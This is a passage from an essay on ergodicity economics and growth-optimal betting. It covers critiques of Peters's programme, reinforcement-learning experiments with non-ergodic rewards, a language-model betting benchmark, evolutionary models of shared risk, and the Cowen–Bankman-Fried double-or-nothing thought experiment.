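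Bets that mix fixed sums with percentages are harder still for Peters and Adamou's method. Suppose heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails costs $40. With $100, the first toss is once again a chance to win $50 or lose $40. The method needs a transformation v that rises by the same amount with every heads and falls by a constant amount with every tails, whatever the player's wealth. The first condition makes v grow like a logarithm and the second makes it grow like a straight line, so no function meets both.

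Their more basic rule is to prefer whichever gamble will almost certainly be ahead after a long enough time. This rule needs no v and can compare a gamble with gains in dollars to one with gains in percentages. It favours the Kelly stake over the additive game because compounding eventually overtakes fixed gains, although a typical player who starts with $100 is ahead with the additive game for about the first 530 rounds.

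The basic rule also fails for the mixed toss. Of players who start with $100, one in eight is broke after three tosses. For those who get rich early, a $40 loss is minor, and their wealth keeps growing by about 22% a round. Neither outcome has probability one, so the rule ranks the game neither above nor below keeping the $100. Peters and Adamou's conditions exclude such cases by requiring every player to have the same long-run growth rate. A person with a utility function that covers all the outcomes can at least decide whether to play.

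### Ford and Kay, and the charge of pseudoscience

The longest public exchange appeared in *Econ Journal Watch*. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe the programme as traditional growth maximization with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that growth-based approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty needs psychology. The first claim is too strong if it concerns choices in a given environment, because with multiplicative dynamics a growth maximizer and a person with logarithmic utility make the same choices. The second is consistent with the difficulty growth-based approaches have with one-off and mixed bets, where a person has to rely on some attitude to risk.

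Eleven supporters of the programme, including Peters, answered Ford and Kay in the same issue. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) understood Ford and Kay to mean that the growth criterion works only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They replied that uncertainty in those cases is large by any reasonable measure. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) responded that the eleven had misread them and that the criticism "remains unanswered".

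The results of betting the Kelly stake help to explain how both sides could feel misunderstood. After 100 rounds, the middle two-thirds of players have average growth of between −0.5% and 1.7% a round. After 10,000 rounds, that range has narrowed to between 0.5% and 0.7%, but the ratio between the fortunes at its top and bottom has risen from about 9 to about 5 billion. Players' fortunes therefore become much harder to predict even as their growth rates become easier to predict. Hulme and colleagues are right that a great deal of uncertainty remains, but a person who ranks options by growth rate alone gives it no weight. Samuelson was arguing about whether to give it weight.

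Hulme and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which their theory and expected utility theory make different predictions. People's choices did shift in these experiments, but the shift has other explanations. Doctor and colleagues add that even a successful refutation of expected utility theory as a description of behaviour would not be new. The economist Maurice Allais gave a famous counterexample in 1953, and many economists have since moved to prospect theory or other generalizations.

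Toda, a mathematical economist at the University of California San Diego, first made the charge of pseudoscience in 2023. Part of his case is a comparison with Wikipedia's list of the signs of pseudoscience, which is a blunt instrument. His main argument is that the programme makes no falsifiable predictions, and his own worked example counts against it. An investor divides money between a safe asset that returns r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. The growth-maximizing share in the risky asset is

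(μ − r)/σ².

In expected utility theory with the usual family of utility functions, the share of wealth an investor puts into stocks is the growth-maximizing share divided by a personal coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If stocks return 8% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 2%, the growth maximizer puts 150% of their wealth into stocks and borrows the extra. An investor with γ = 3 puts in 50%. Since γ varies from person to person and nobody can observe it directly, the growth rule's prediction is easier to refute. The rule looks wrong as a description of ordinary investors, but it is testable. The Copenhagen experiments could also have contradicted the programme's predictions.

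Toda has a better argument about scope. He imagines an investor who lives for three periods, earns an income in each, and decides each time how much to spend and how to invest the rest. He writes that a competent doctoral student can solve this with standard theory, and asks what a growth maximizer would do. A literal growth maximizer would spend nothing, because any spending lowers wealth. Doctor and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary life, in which people want to avoid sharp temporary falls in income and to spend more while they raise children. In the 2024 version of his paper, Toda notes that Hulme and colleagues say a mapping between the two theories exists, but he finds it unclear how this would solve his problem. Mapping utility functions onto wealth dynamics does not by itself determine how much anyone should spend.

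### Which axiom a growth maximizer breaks

If Peters rejects expected utility theory, a growth maximizer ought to violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies independence as the one violated. On this view, the right utility function depends on the whole process a person is in, so their preference between two gambles can depend on what else is bundled with the gambles.

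The usual argument against violating independence is that others can exploit anyone who does. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers a plan with B to a plan with A when a coin toss may bring C instead. A trader charges a small fee to switch the plan from A to B before the toss. If the coin rules out C, the trader charges a second fee to switch back to A, so the customer has paid two fees to end up with what they had at the start. The philosopher Edward McClennen's answer, which he called resolute choice, is to settle on the best overall plan and refuse the second trade. According to the post, growth maximizers do this naturally, because they judge the whole trajectory and then carry out the plan. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that the post does not address the arguments against resolute choice.

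The Kelly player does not need such resolve, because maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth is ordinary expected utility maximization, which satisfies independence. A player who forgot the plan and recalculated before every toss of Peters's coin would still stake 25% of current wealth each time, whatever had happened so far. Since the player never comes to prefer a different plan, they would not pay the trader to change it.

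Allais's counterexample, which the post uses as evidence against independence, does not fit growth maximization either. Most people prefer a sure €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. These choices violate independence because the two pairs differ only in an 89% component that both options in each pair share. Someone with logarithmic utility takes the gamble in the first pair and the chance of €5 million in the second, unless their total wealth is below about ten cents. A risk-neutral person chooses the same way, so neither of Peters's two main criteria produces the choices most people make.

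A defender of the post can reply that Peters's maximizer is not simply a person with logarithmic utility, because the maximizer is risk neutral under additive dynamics. The two do choose differently when large fixed sums are at stake. But the maximizer can violate independence only by ranking lotteries that mix additive and multiplicative dynamics, and Peters's method often provides no function for ranking them.

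Lawson keeps the independence axiom but applies it to preferences over whole wealth processes. He adds an ergodicity axiom, under which agents rank processes by the long-run growth of transformed wealth. A growth maximizer would then be an expected utility maximizer whose utility function comes from the wealth dynamics. However, Lawson only sketches the proof of his main theorem, and his axioms conflict when wealth compounds. He defines a mixture of two processes as a portfolio with part of the money in each. If three savings accounts pay 3%, 2% and 1% a year, his version of continuity requires some split between the 3% and 1% accounts to be less attractive than the 2% account. But any money in the 3% account eventually dwarfs the money in the 1% account, so every split grows at 3% in the long run and beats the 2% account.

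Von Neumann and Morgenstern's mixtures are lotteries, which avoid this clash but expose a different gap. Someone might have to choose between the 2% account and a lottery with a 99% chance of the 3% account and a 1% chance of the 1% account. A person who averages long-run growth rates values the lottery at 2.98%, takes it, and satisfies all four conditions. Peters and Adamou's basic rule doesn't rank the two options, because the lottery has a 1% chance of leaving the person poorer than the 2% account would, however long they wait. Someone who follows only that rule therefore violates completeness and needs some further attitude to risk to choose.

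## What the coin toss implies for artificial agents and for very large bets

People bring their own attitude to risk to a gamble, but an artificial agent has only the objective its designer gives it. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. Its objective is usually to maximise the expected value of that total, which is how standard textbooks define its goal.

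### The coin toss as a training task

Peters, Dominik Baumann and others turned the coin toss into a task of this kind in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*. The agent starts with $100, chooses what share of its money to stake in each round, and receives its gain or loss as the reward. An agent that maximizes expected total reward should stake everything, as a risk-neutral player would.

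The team trained an agent on 100,000 episodes with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median run turned $100 into $0.00025, and the mean was $115. The agent had not quite learned to stake everything, since a player who does that ends with a median of about 10^−21 dollars. Across a million runs, the mean rose to about $48,000. According to the team, the agent had a few enormous wins in training and learned to value the risky stakes that produced them.

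They then changed only the reward, from the change in money to the change in its logarithm. PPO now reached a median of $5,645 and a mean of $15,883. A constant stake of about 10% would give almost exactly these figures, so the agent probably staked less than the Kelly fraction of 25%, which gives a median of about $49,800.

Baumann and colleagues begin their tutorial on the subject with a delivery robot. It earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct one will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

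The comparison covers only one trip, which weakens the objection to expected value. A robot that always takes the direct route has an expected lifetime total of 8,910 points, however long the job lasts. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. If the routes are instead compared over equal time, with two direct trips for every safe one, the safe route is ahead after about 1,900 time steps. An agent that maximizes expected total reward over a long enough working life therefore already avoids the crowd.

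Some reinforcement learning methods maximize average reward per step over unlimited time, which is similar to the time average that Peters wants. They would handle the robot correctly, since the direct route's average falls to zero while the safe route earns 4 points a step. They fail on the coin toss because, as Baumann and colleagues explain, they take the expected value before letting time go to infinity. At the full stake, the expected gain per round keeps growing, so these methods also recommend staking everything.

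### Changing the reward, the objective or the training

A designer who knows that rewards compound can take the logarithm by hand. Often nobody has a model of the environment, so *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* proposes learning the transformation from data. The method records how the agent's total return R changes over a run and fits a curve v(R) to the typical squared change at each level. The transformation is then

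h(R) = ∫ dR/√v(R),

which rescales the return so that its swings have roughly the same size everywhere. In the coin toss, swings are proportional to wealth, so the integral is a logarithm. After learning h from one run at the full stake, PPO reached a median of $17,517.

The team also tried the method with a simpler learning algorithm on two standard simulations, with five runs each, changing the equipment between training and testing. In cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, they doubled the pole's length, and the new method scored slightly better than ordinary training. In reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target, they made one link 50% longer. The ordinary agent then scored close to the minimum, while the agent trained on transformed returns still succeeded. These tests measure whether a policy still works after the equipment changes. Nothing compounds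 in reacher, so the result is weak evidence that non-ergodicity was the original problem. The method also needs a whole run of returns before it can update the agent, and it ignores the agent's state, although the right transformation may depend on it.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, change the objective instead. Their agent maximizes

(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × time-average growth rate,

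where the designer sets λ between 0 and 1. When rewards compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors estimates the second term. For other tasks Sheng and Baumann use a substitute, which adds up the rewards from N consecutive steps, takes the N-th root of the size of the sum and keeps its sign. They tested this in cart-pole and in Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The median score beat that of a standard method for every non-zero λ they tried in Lunar Lander and for most values in cart-pole. With λ = 1, the algorithm also learned to win at the coin toss.

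The substitute is not really a growth rate, though. In cart-pole, each balanced step earns one point, so five steps give the fifth root of 5, about 1.38, but nothing in the task has grown by 38%. Taking the root shrinks large totals relative to small ones, and that alone may explain the improvement. The designer also has to tune λ and N, and the algorithm so far works only where the agent picks from a fixed list of actions.

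Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and has the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, carrying its money forward. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action and a risky one. If the risky action is Peters's coin with adjustable odds and the safe action leaves wealth unchanged, an expected-value maximizer switches to the safe action once the chance of tails exceeds 56%, and a growth maximizer switches at 44%. Agents trained on single rounds switch near 56%, and agents trained on repeated rounds switch near 44%. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, extended the approach to neural networks that can choose from a continuous range of actions. Their agents did better in the coin toss than agents with single-step training.

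Oddly, this works even though repetition does not change which action has the highest expected final wealth. According to Baumann and colleagues, part of the reason is that enormous wins become exceptionally rare in long episodes, so the agent sees something close to the typical result. If so, the agent learns to maximize growth because its training sample leaves out the runs that account for most of the expected value. With far more training, it might learn to gamble again.

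Researchers have tried these methods only in simple environments, and Baumann and colleagues note that the field has no principled measure of how non-ergodic its usual test problems are.

### Whether expected value or the reward is at fault

The agent that PPO trained on log wealth was still maximizing expected total reward, so the coin toss gives no reason to abandon expected value as the form of an agent's objective. The problem is the choice of reward, because a designer who wants one agent to stay solvent but rewards it in dollars has left out part of that aim.

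*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* suggests that the ergodicity approach is more fundamental than a theory of preferences because it applies to machines, which have no psychology. But a machine's designer has aims, and different aims can call for different rewards in the same game. A firm that runs 10,000 agents on separate coins and pools their money after every round should want each agent to stake everything. Likewise, the direct route is better for the delivery company on every trip if replacing a lost robot costs less than 910 points.

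Log wealth may not be the right reward either. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, studied a player who has to stop and take a further loss if wealth falls to a fixed floor. In their continuous-time model, the best fixed stake is below the Kelly stake whenever the player could hit the floor before the game ends. An observer who did not know about the floor would conclude that the player was unusually risk-averse.

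A suitable reward also does not make an agent good at betting. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (April 2026) gave language models a simulated season of English football to bet on and scored them by the change in log wealth. Every model lost money on average over five runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and several models went broke in at least one run. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task hard, but the rules allowed penny bets, so a model that found no good bets could have kept nearly all its money.

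Grady and colleagues explain that a bettor's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds. Errors are costly because the Kelly formula turns overconfidence into large stakes. Someone who believes that Peters's fair coin lands heads 60% of the time would stake 70% of their wealth on each toss and lose about 1.4% a round in the long run.

### A claim about the limits of machine learning

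Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use the coin toss in *Why machines will still not rule the world* to argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. A machine-learning system fits a model to past data, and the usual guarantees hold only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, and that no past sample represents the future behaviour of such systems. They conclude that nobody will ever model them adequately.

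Peters's coin does not support this argument. Its odds and growth factors never change, and anyone who watches 10,000 tosses can estimate the chance of heads to within about one percentage point. The learned transformation needed only one run. A machine can therefore fully learn how wealth in the game behaves, even though that wealth is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that "the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems".

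Without the coin, Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on the rules changing between training and use. Such changes make machine learning difficult, but they are a different property from non-ergodicity. A football season is closer to what they have in mind, since teams change during it, and the models in KellyBench adapted poorly. But an agent can update its estimates as conditions change. Bill Benter, whose methods Grady and colleagues describe, made a fortune betting on Hong Kong horse races by combining a computer model with the public odds. To show impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would need to prove that no amount of updating is ever good enough, and non-ergodicity alone does not prove that.

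### Many copies and one shared risk

Collins uses an evolutionary model to show when expected-value maximizers can prosper. Each animal either has one offspring for certain or tosses a fair coin to have an average of 1.5 or 0.6. Growth maximizers refuse the gamble, so their numbers stay constant. Expected-value maximizers accept it, and when each animal tosses its own coin, a starting population of 10,000 grows by close to 5% a generation. Some carriers of their genes win and others lose in each generation, so the genes spread at about the average rate, and in the long run expected-value maximizers far outnumber growth maximizers.

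A new type is vulnerable to bad luck while it is rare. When Collins started with a single expected-value maximizer, its line failed to spread in about 70% of 10,000 simulations. Once there are more than a few copies, good and bad luck mostly average out across them.

The result reverses if all the descendants of one animal share the same toss. Each family line then behaves like a single player in Peters's game. In Collins's simulation of 10,000 lines, one line made up 53% of the population after 100 generations, and every line had died out by 1,000 generations.

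He gives a starker example with imaginary animals called tribbles, which have three offspring each and breed either in a valley or on a plateau. In three generations out of four the sun kills all the young on the plateau, and in the fourth a flood kills all those in the valley. Breeding in the valley gives the most expected offspring, 2.25, but a population that breeds only there dies out in the first flood. The population grows fastest in the long run, by about 71% a generation, when three-quarters breed in the valley and a quarter on the plateau.

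The same distinction applies to copies of an artificial agent. A company with thousands of delivery robots can budget for losing 1% of them on each trip if the accidents are independent. If the robots all run the same software and one fault can disable them together, having thousands of them doesn't protect the company against that fault.

### Doubling the world or ending it

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a much larger bet. At the time, Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year. He was also a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He described himself as a utilitarian and said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral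 about social welfare.

Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised caveats, such as whether a second Earth would double the value and how anyone could know the odds, but accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

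Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 Earths, with a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of none. The game lasts about two rounds on average before everything is lost.

Supporters of the ergodicity view within effective altruism argue that this is the error Peters identified, on a larger scale. Expected value averages over many possible worlds, but humanity has only one, and repeated play almost certainly destroys it. They would still use expected value to judge bets that are small or happen once, but would use growth to judge bets that repeat and compound. On their account, someone can refuse Cowen's game without claiming that additional lives matter less when many already exist.

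Collins's distinction between independent and shared risks helps explain the appeal of this view. Suppose every Earth faced its own 51/49 bet. A population that starts with one Earth would then have about a 4% chance of never dying out, and one that starts with 100 would have about a 98% chance. In Cowen's game, a single toss decides the fate of every Earth, so winning earlier rounds doesn't make the next one any safer.

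Critics reply that none of this refutes someone who is truly risk-neutral. Bankman-Fried could accept that survival is very unlikely and still hold that a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths is worth the risk, because his calculation already includes the near-certainty of ruin. Showing that he is wrong requires arguing that value does not add up in this way, an ethical claim that the arithmetic of repeated bets cannot establish.

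Repetition also doesn't seem to be the source of the mistake. A single round has a 49% chance of ending the world, and most people would be appalled by it, but a rule that still uses expected value for one-off bets recommends playing. Applying the logarithm to single bets avoids this but is far too strict. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule rejects any chance of ruin, even one in a billion, whatever the prize. Doing nothing also carries some risk of extinction, so every option is infinitely bad under this rule, and it cannot rank them.

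Some supporters argue that extinction is an infinite loss because it removes all future generations. This does not follow if the future is already at risk. With a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year and constant well-being, the expected future is worth only about 1,000 years of present well-being. If the future did have infinite value, a 51% chance of it would also have infinite expected value, so comparing expected values could not favor either option. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he had no good account of infinities.

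A risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, because playing one more round always raises the expected value. But a player who never stops ends up with nothing, with probability one, so choices that each look like an improvement add up to the worst possible plan. Risk neutrality therefore gives no best plan for a game with no limit on the number of rounds, although it remains consistent for any game with a fixed end.

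Expected utility theory can avoid this if utility grows more slowly than the number of Earths, but the choice of function matters. With square-root utility, a 51% chance of doubling has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72 times that of the present world, so the player refuses. They accept any chance above about 71%. At 90% they would play every round they could, although the chance of surviving 60 rounds is below 0.2%. A utility function with an upper limit eventually stops the player at any odds short of certainty, because beyond some point doubling adds too little to justify the risk. But it also implies that another Earth full of people then counts for almost nothing, which a utilitarian like Bankman-Fried would reject.
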